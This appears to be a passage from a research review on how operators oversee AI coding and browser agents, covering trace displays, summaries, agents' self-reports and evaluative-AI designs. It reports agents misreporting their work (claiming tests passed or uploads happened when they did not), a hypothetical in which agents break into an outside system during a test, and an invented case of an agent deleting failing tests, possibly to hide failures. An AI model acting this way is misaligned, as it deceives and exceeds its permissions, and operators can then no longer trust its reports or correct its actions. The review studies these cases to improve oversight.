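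Once people know something has gone wrong, they can look for the problem in the trace, the step-by-step record of an agent's actions. In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) built VibeTrace, a display that draws a coding agent's trace as a branching diagram and marks errors in red. They compared it with the text record in OpenCode, an existing coding agent.

Twenty people with experience of coding agents answered ten multiple-choice questions, five with VibeTrace and five with the text record. The questions were about what the agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. Participants answered 95 per cent correctly with VibeTrace, taking an average of 44 seconds per question, and 76 per cent correctly with the text record, taking about 100 seconds.

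This is good evidence that a clearer display helps people find information in a trace when they have a question to answer. But Yan and colleagues combined the three kinds of question in their overall results, so the 19-point gain could come mostly from finding errors or mostly from explaining them. The questions also told people what to look for, while the operator of a real agent would have to decide that herself.

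One user's experience shows the difference between finding an error and explaining it. He had asked an agent to compare two ways of building a chat application and present the results as a web page. The display showed three errors in red. The first was a temporary limit on web searches and did no lasting harm. The other two looked like separate problems, an overlong command and an invalid request, but both happened because the agent lacked the tool it needed to write files. The red marks led the user to the errors, but he learned the common cause from a summary at the end of the trace.

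In *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, Joshi (2026) tested explanations more directly. Ten technical and ten non-technical participants each examined three failed runs: one with only the trace, one with the trace and an explanation from a general-purpose language model, and one with a structured report containing a diagram, an explanation and recommendations. Technical participants identified the cause correctly 42 per cent of the time with the trace alone, 68 per cent with the language model's explanation and 89 per cent with the structured report. The corresponding figures for non-technical participants were 18, 52 and 76 per cent.

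These differences are large but deserve little weight. Each person saw only one failure in each condition, and the structured report stated the cause that participants then had to identify. The paper's figures also conflict, with one planning failure listed among 32 in one place and the share of planning failures given as 43.8 per cent elsewhere. Participants knew from the start that the agent had failed, so the experiment could not measure whether they would notice a failure.

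### Summaries compared with full traces

A summary of an agent's actions saves reading time but can leave out an important step. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) investigated this problem in three studies of 12 people each. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays its plan, actions and screenshots.

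In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once with the full trace available. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them got the correct answer.

The second study compared three kinds of summary of finished tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a text summary linked statements to screenshots, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants could also open the full trace. They recognised 39 per cent of the wrong answers as wrong with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the text summary and 65 per cent with the specification.

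Each summary came with different tasks, so some of these differences may reflect how hard the errors were to find. The participants' reasons are more informative. Several who accepted a wrong answer said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show a sensible sequence of steps even if the agent did one of them badly, so it supports the frame that everything went as planned. The list of assumptions gives people something specific to question by drawing attention to choices the agent made without asking.

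In the third study, the researchers connected the specification to the full trace and compared this display with the original one. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of which were wrong.

| | Original trace | Trace with specification |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Average time when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they missed an error (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

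The new display may have saved time, but there were too few participants to be sure. The published averages imply that it did not help them detect errors, since they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the two extra correct judgements came from fewer false alarms. Their confidence in the answers they wrongly accepted rose by more than a point with the new display.

The specification's check marks may have contributed to this. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's own trace, so participants who trusted them were relying on the agent's account of its work. If the trace wrongly listed a requirement as met, the display also marked it as met.

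### When the agent writes the account

Coding agents usually finish a task with a short report. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared such reports with automatically recorded actions in 5,851 sessions from real developers. A typical session contained 59 actions, and the report made four claims. On average, the reports referred to 9 per cent of the actions.

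A useful report has to omit most actions, so this figure alone does not show that reports mislead anyone. Some individual claims were more worrying. One report stated that all tests had passed, although the agent had only searched the test files, not run them. Another stated that the agent had uploaded its changes, but the record contained no upload.

The study can't establish how common such claims are. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 claims by hand and found supporting actions for 36, but all 99 came from the claims that simple matching rules could not settle. A language model classified 66 of the same 99 as supported, but it agreed so poorly with the human check that the researchers drew no conclusions from its results.

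They also tested whether reports describe what the agent had planned rather than what it did. They reduced the plan, the record and the report to sequences of action types, such as reading, writing and running commands. Then they calculated:

index = (share of the report that matches the plan) − (share of the report that matches the record)

The matching steps have to occur in the same order. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads the file and edits it twice, but reports that it read, edited and tested. All three reported steps match the plan and two match the record, so the index is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. A positive index means the report is closer to the plan than to the record.

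The index was positive in 39 per cent of the 2,327 sessions with all three sequences, and it rose as agents departed further from their plans (correlation 0.55). Part of this rise follows from the formula. When the record contains every planned step in order, any part of the report that matches the plan also matches the record, so the index cannot be positive. The correlation therefore overstates how much the reports changed. Still, a report that follows the plan rather than the record could hide the observation that would lead an operator to question her frame. For example, it could say that the agent ran the tests, as she expected, when the agent had skipped them.

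Nobody read the reports in this study, so it shows how an agent's account can mislead people but not how often it does. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, for example, one participant believed from the trace that the agent had added three items to a food order, but the browser showed only two. By contrast, the 12 developers whom Yan and colleagues interviewed before building VibeTrace doubted agents' summaries and preferred to see the recorded actions.

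A fair experiment would show people the same run with either an accurate or an inaccurate report and ask them to predict what the agent would do next. It should also include a group with no report, because even an accurate report might discourage people from opening the run's trace.

### During the work and afterwards

None of these experiments randomly assigned people to see information either while an agent worked or after it had finished. The existing evidence suggests that each timing has a different problem.

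Operators may not watch an agent while it works. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, whose residents pay different prices. Only two participants noticed, one after a prompt from Magentic-UI and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Most participants wanted to do something else while the agent ran. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners said they skipped or gave up on reading agents' reasoning because it took too much time or there was too much of it. One felt that following it closely would make him "more of a maintainer of AI" than someone who benefits from it.

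Afterwards, people can read at their own pace, but they have more to read and the agent has already acted. VibeTrace reduces the second problem by letting users return to an earlier step and give new instructions from there. One user asked an agent to build an application that suggests meals, and disliked the colours and visual style of the finished version. He went back to just before development began, kept the earlier planning, and told the agent to agree on a design with him first. The trace helped him correct the problem, but he had noticed it by looking at the finished application.

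In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of websites designed to manipulate their users, participants supervised an agent called Operator by watching recordings of it, so everyone saw the same behaviour without long waits. Researchers could use such recordings to test the timing of explanations by showing one to half the participants when an anomaly occurs and to the other half at the end. This would not test whether people would have been watching a real agent.

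An explanation given afterwards can also change as investigators learn more. In a hypothetical case, agents break into an outside computer system while taking a test. Investigators first assume the agents wanted to steal the answers, so they look for stolen files. After reading the agents' messages, they decide the agents mainly wanted to know how the test was scored, and start to examine what the agents had learned about it. An operator who had read only the first account would still be using a frame that the investigators had replaced.

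## System designs based on sensemaking theory

Several researchers have used sensemaking theory to design AI systems. Some of these systems present rival explanations, because a person who receives only one account of an event has nothing to compare it with. Others let people think before showing them an explanation. Most of these systems help someone make a decision, such as diagnosing a patient, so they need some adapting for an operator who wants to understand an agent.

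### Evaluative AI

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller proposed evaluative AI, which several other designs build on. An evaluative AI system gives evidence for and against the hypotheses a person is considering, instead of recommending an answer and defending it. Miller bases this on the data-frame model, treating a frame as a more general kind of hypothesis.

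Miller compares the two approaches to two friends, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always tells you what to do and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and then gives you the evidence for and against it. Only three people in an audience of more than 100 told Miller they would prefer Bluster.

In his example, a doctor is diagnosing a skin lesion that could belong to any of seven categories.

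1. The system narrows the options by highlighting three likely diagnoses, without recommending one.
2. The doctor chooses which diagnosis to examine.
3. The system shows the evidence on both sides. For basal cell carcinoma, the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding count in favour. Its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against.
4. The doctor examines other diagnoses in the same way and can compare any two of them.
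5. The doctor decides, using knowledge the system lacks, and records the evidence and the rejected alternatives in case the question comes up again.

Miller begins his argument against recommendations with experiments in which explanations did little to improve decisions. Many people followed a recommendation without studying the explanation, and others ignored both. He thinks recommendations cause part of this problem because they draw attention to one hypothesis, and the explanation then gives only the evidence for it. Asking "why not B?" doesn't help much, because a contrastive answer gives the weaknesses of B but not its strengths. In data-frame terms, the explanation helps people elaborate the machine's frame but gives them little reason to question it.

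He also cites a study of trainee anaesthetists by Rudolph (2003). Those who fixated on their first diagnosis did poorly, but those who kept an open mind did not do much better. The best decisions came from trainees who settled on a diagnosis early and then looked for evidence against it. This result fits the data-frame model, which conflicts with the advice to stay uncommitted, and suggests that the most useful part of Miller's design is the evidence against a person's current frame.

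Miller acknowledges that people who ignore explanations might ignore this evidence too, but he hopes that having control over what they examine will make them more interested. The design also demands more effort, so he recommends it for infrequent decisions with serious consequences, when people have time to explore.

### Experiments with house prices and incomes

Miller and others tested the idea a year later. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked 302 people to judge whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price, based on six features such as age and location. The researchers measured how much each feature supported a price with its weight of evidence:

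weight = log [ P(feature | this price) / P(feature | any other price) ]

For example, if 60 per cent of high-priced houses are new but only 20 per cent of other houses are, newness is three times as common among the high-priced ones. Its weight is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1, which is positive, so newness supports a high price. A negative weight would count against a high price, and a weight of zero would make no difference.

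One group saw the AI's prediction and the weights for the predicted price. A second saw the same weights but not the prediction. The third, which represented evaluative AI, saw the weights for all three prices and no prediction. In the table, over-reliance is the share of wrong predictions that people followed, and under-reliance is the share of correct predictions that they didn't follow. The Brier score measures how far people's stated probabilities were from the truth, so lower is better.

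| | Prediction and its evidence (102 people) | Evidence for the hidden prediction (99) | Evidence for all three prices (101) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Over-reliance | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Under-reliance | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Time for the task | 17.9 min | 18.6 min | 18.1 min |

The third group made significantly better judgements than the other two and took no longer. Over-reliance fell by the same amount in both groups that did not see a prediction, which suggests that hiding the prediction reduced it. Under-reliance was 41 per cent in the second group, whose members did not know which price their evidence supported, and 24 per cent in the third, whose members saw the evidence for every price.

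However, the AI was wrong about six of the 12 houses, which favours any design that makes people less likely to follow it. If everyone who avoided a wrong prediction chose the right price, the percentages imply that people made mistakes on about 46 per cent of houses with recommendations and 39 per cent with evaluative AI. If the AI were right nine times out of ten, and people responded to its right and wrong predictions as they did before, they would make mistakes on about 23 per cent of houses with recommendations and 27 per cent with evaluative AI, so recommendations would be better. The two designs would lead to equal numbers of mistakes if the AI were right about three-quarters of the time. However, people might respond differently to a more accurate AI.

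In a second study, 95 other people explained their choices in writing. For 10 of the 12 houses, people who saw evidence for every price referred to the evidence more often than the other groups did. Relying on this evidence also made them vulnerable when it was misleading. For one expensive house, all the evidence supported a medium price, and all the participants chose medium. A display of rival hypotheses cannot correct a wrong frame if the evidence supports that frame.

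In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) found no such benefit. He asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income, using 20 characteristics such as age, education and part-time work. In the evaluative AI group, participants could click one button to see evidence for an above-median income and another to see evidence against it.

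| | People | Brier score | Time per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62 | 0.200 | 41 s |
| Recommendation only | 77 | 0.173 | 41 s |
| Evidence only, always visible | 64 | 0.185 | 56 s |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 s |
| Evaluative AI | 91 | 0.230 | 52 s |

Evaluative AI had the worst average score, close to the 0.25 people would get by answering 50 per cent every time. But the scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.154), so the experiment doesn't show that the design made scores worse. Evaluative AI did make people significantly slower than those with no AI or only a recommendation. The groups reported similar mental effort.

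Kornowicz asked participants how they had decided, but did not measure over-reliance as Le and colleagues did. Those without AI mentioned an average of 3.1 of the person's characteristics, compared with 1.6 in the evaluative AI group. He suggests people may have left some of the thinking to the AI. They may also have had less reason to list characteristics when they could mention the AI's evidence instead.

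Several differences could explain why the two experiments disagree. Kornowicz's AI was right for 15 of the 20 people in his sample (75 per cent), which is about the accuracy at which we would expect no advantage, based on the house-price results. It was also only slightly more accurate than unaided participants, so participants had little to gain from it. Each participant made only four estimates, which makes the scores noisy. There were also only two possible answers, so evidence against one was evidence for the other, and participants had no third possibility to discover.

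Letting people choose what they examine, as Miller wants, may also be part of the problem, because they can skip evidence that would have changed their minds. Only 57 of the 91 people in the evaluative AI group opened both sides of the evidence every time.

Measuring only how often people are right can hide another effect. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared five designs with 290 people in Britain, who judged whether a theme was present in a text. The designs included no AI, a recommendation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, a recommendation with other interpretations to explore, and evidence without a recommendation. The experiment separated sensitivity (how well people told the two kinds of text apart) from the criterion (how readily they said yes). If H is the share of real themes people reported and F the share of false alarms, the criterion is:

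c = −0.5 [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, and sensitivity is Z(H) − Z(F). Suppose one group reports 84 per cent of real themes with 16 per cent false alarms, and another reports 93 per cent with 31 per cent false alarms. Both have a sensitivity of about 2, but the bias measure, c, is 0 for the first group and about −0.5 for the second, which reports themes more readily. As the title suggests, the designs differed in bias rather than performance. A display could likewise make operators more suspicious of an agent without making them better at recognising its mistakes.

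Neither Le and colleagues nor Kornowicz recorded what people believed before they saw the evidence, so their results show whether people reached better judgements but not whether anyone gave up a wrong frame.

### The skin-cancer prototype

Zheng and colleagues, including Miller, give users more control over the evidence. Their prototype, based on their formal version of the data-frame model, shows a close-up image of a skin lesion beside a list of evidence and possible diagnoses. The software estimates seven features that dermatologists look for, such as streaks, then predicts a diagnosis from those features alone.

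A doctor can correct any feature she thinks the software has misread. A heat map shows which part of the image led to each estimate, and if she marks another suspicious area, the software suggests what it might be. Her corrections change the predictions because the final step uses only the listed features.

The set of diagnoses changes with the evidence. The software selects the set by conformal prediction, a method that lists enough answers to include the right one a chosen share of the time, such as 90 per cent. A difficult image therefore tends to produce a longer list. In the published example, the software adds melanoma to the list after the user corrects the evidence. The doctor can also add a diagnosis herself.

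For each diagnosis, the display separates supporting from contradicting evidence, using the weights from the last step of the prediction. Blue points mark evidence the doctor has confirmed, and grey points mark evidence nobody has checked. She can remove evidence or move it from one side to the other.

This freedom can reinforce a user's mistake. A doctor who has fixated on a diagnosis of a harmless mole could delete the evidence for melanoma, and the software would then produce the same diagnosis. This would look like a second opinion but would only reflect her edits. A record of those edits, however, would show which observations she had dismissed. Researchers need this information to tell a fixated person from a well-informed one.

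The paper reports no user test. Zheng and colleagues planned a study with dermatologists, but no results appear to have been published yet.

*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (2026) proposes a similar kind of control. The proposed system represents evidence as arguments that support or attack each hypothesis, lets users dispute the initial weights or add arguments and hypotheses, and then ranks the hypotheses. The paper treats this ranking as the system's preference rather than a decision, but people may still fixate on the top-ranked hypothesis. Miller raised the same concern about showing a probability for each option.

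### Designs from other sensemaking traditions

Kaur and colleagues start from Weick's work on organisations instead of the data-frame model. They turn each of his seven properties of sensemaking into a claim about explanations of AI systems.

| Property | Claim about explanations |
|---|---|
| Identity | People accept the explanations that support a positive view of themselves |
| Social context | The same explanation can work differently in another team or culture |
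| Retrospection | Explaining before people have reflected harms their understanding |
| Enactment | The order in which people see explanations affects what they understand |
| Ongoing activity | Interruptions, and the emotions they cause, change what people understand |
| Extracted cues | Highlighting different parts of an explanation leads to different understandings |
| Plausibility | People who have a plausible explanation are not inclined to look for the accurate one |

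The claim about retrospection matters most for when explanations are shown. Kaur and colleagues imagine a radiologist using software that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays and highlights the areas that influenced its prediction. Some are in the lungs, but others are near the edge of the image, where markings reflect how the X-ray was taken. A radiologist who sees the highlights immediately may accept the lung areas as the explanation and excuse the rest, perhaps by supposing that the patient moved. If she first had to think about what the explanation might be, she might notice that the software was relying on those markings.

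Kaur and colleagues argue for this claim but do not test it, and related experiments give it mixed support. Miller describes work by Buçinca and others in which making people think before they saw a recommendation slightly reduced over-reliance but did not significantly improve their performance, and they liked this approach least. Le and colleagues cite studies of radiologists who used the AI's advice less when they decided first, even though the AI was more accurate. Reflection may help people question the frame a machine offers but also make them more attached to their own.

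Some system designs based on sensemaking theory draw on organisations that avoid disasters in dangerous work, such as air traffic control. A system that predicts diagnoses could show a doctor patients with similar symptoms but a different diagnosis, or list the symptoms that mattered least to its prediction. It could also ask each member of the medical team to review the case separately before they discuss it. All of these make it more likely that someone will notice an anomaly.

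In *Clarity in Complexity*, Gagnon, DeRegt and Lapointe (2025) reviewed 114 papers and concluded that explainability is a process between an AI system and its users, not a property of the system. They suggest that a system could build several models of a situation, check them for inconsistencies, and show users the evidence against its main conclusion. They have not tested this design with users.

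They also want systems to learn from past conversations what a user knows and expects. This could make explanations clearer, but an explanation tailored to a user's expectations may fit too easily into a frame the user ought to replace. Their proposal to show contradictory evidence would partly guard against this.

### Reframing the case and reframing the agent

Most of these designs help a person reframe the case, such as a patient, a house or an image, whereas an operator surprised by an agent has to reframe the agent. Miller notes that people who use a decision tool judge both the case and whether the tool's reasoning is sound.

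| | Reframing the case | Reframing the agent |
|---|---|---|
| What needs explaining | A patient's symptoms | The agent's deletion of three tests |
| Possible explanations | Different diseases | Repairing code, hiding failures, removing obsolete tests |
| Useful evidence | Examinations and laboratory results | Recorded actions, instructions and file histories |
| What a better frame predicts | How the illness will develop | What the agent will do next |

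Evaluative AI is designed to focus the user's attention on the case rather than the tool. This makes sense for a doctor, who can often judge a lesion without knowing how the software reached its prediction. It would be less useful to the coding agent's operator. Suppose a system gave her good evidence for and against deleting the three tests, and she correctly concluded that the project no longer needed them. This would improve her frame for the project, but she might still have the wrong frame for the agent and expect it to delete any test that fails.

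### What would carry over

The basic format would work for agents if the hypotheses were about the agent's behaviour. After the deletion, a display could list the three accounts with the recorded evidence for and against each. In this invented example, the agent also left a fourth failing test in place and reported it.

| Account | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| It is repairing the code | It edited the faulty file just before the deletion | It wrote no replacement tests |
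| It is hiding failures | All three deleted tests were failing | It kept and reported a fourth failing test |
| It is removing obsolete tests | The project notes list all three | Nobody asked it to tidy up the tests |

The fourth test is the most useful item because the operator can use it to tell whether the agent was hiding failures or removing obsolete tests, and an answer to "why did you delete these three?" would probably not mention it. The operator should also be able to add her own explanation, as in the skin-cancer prototype, because she may, for example, remember an old instruction that the display left out.

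Miller also suggests that a tool could let people reach their own answer and interrupt only when its answer conflicts strongly enough with theirs. This could help an operator who asks no questions because she has no doubts. She could write down what she expects the agent to do, and monitoring software could alert her when the agent's recorded actions differ. Writing this down before reading the agent's explanation would also give her a chance to reflect, as Kaur and colleagues recommend.

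### What would not carry over

The skin-cancer software can show the weights that produced its prediction, although how it recognised each feature in the image is less clear. By contrast, a language-model agent generates its reason for an action as more text, which may not describe what caused the action even if it sounds sensible. An operator can check the agent's claims about what it did against the recorded actions, but those records may not show why it did it.

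For instance, the list of obsolete tests in the project notes is strong evidence only if the agent could not have written it. The display should therefore take its evidence from records outside the agent's control and mark anything that comes from the agent. The agent also should not be the only source of possible accounts, because it might leave out the right one.

Weights of evidence like those in the house-price experiment would also be hard to obtain. Le and colleagues prepared a dataset of 1,920 houses whose prices they knew. To calculate weights for an agent the same way, researchers would need many sessions in which they knew why it had acted, including some where it really was hiding failures. Until they had these sessions, a display could sort the evidence into two columns, but precise numbers beside each item would be misleading.

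Limited time is the other obstacle. Participants in the house-price experiment took about a minute and a half per house, but a captain who has pressed the wrong button near the runway has only seconds to respond.

For machines with well-understood faults, designers could prepare the comparison in advance. A fuel imbalance warning could show "leak" and "both engines drawing from one tank" side by side, with the total fuel expected under each explanation. Designers can't prepare for faults they haven't anticipated, and a short list of familiar causes could make a crew less likely to consider an unlisted one.
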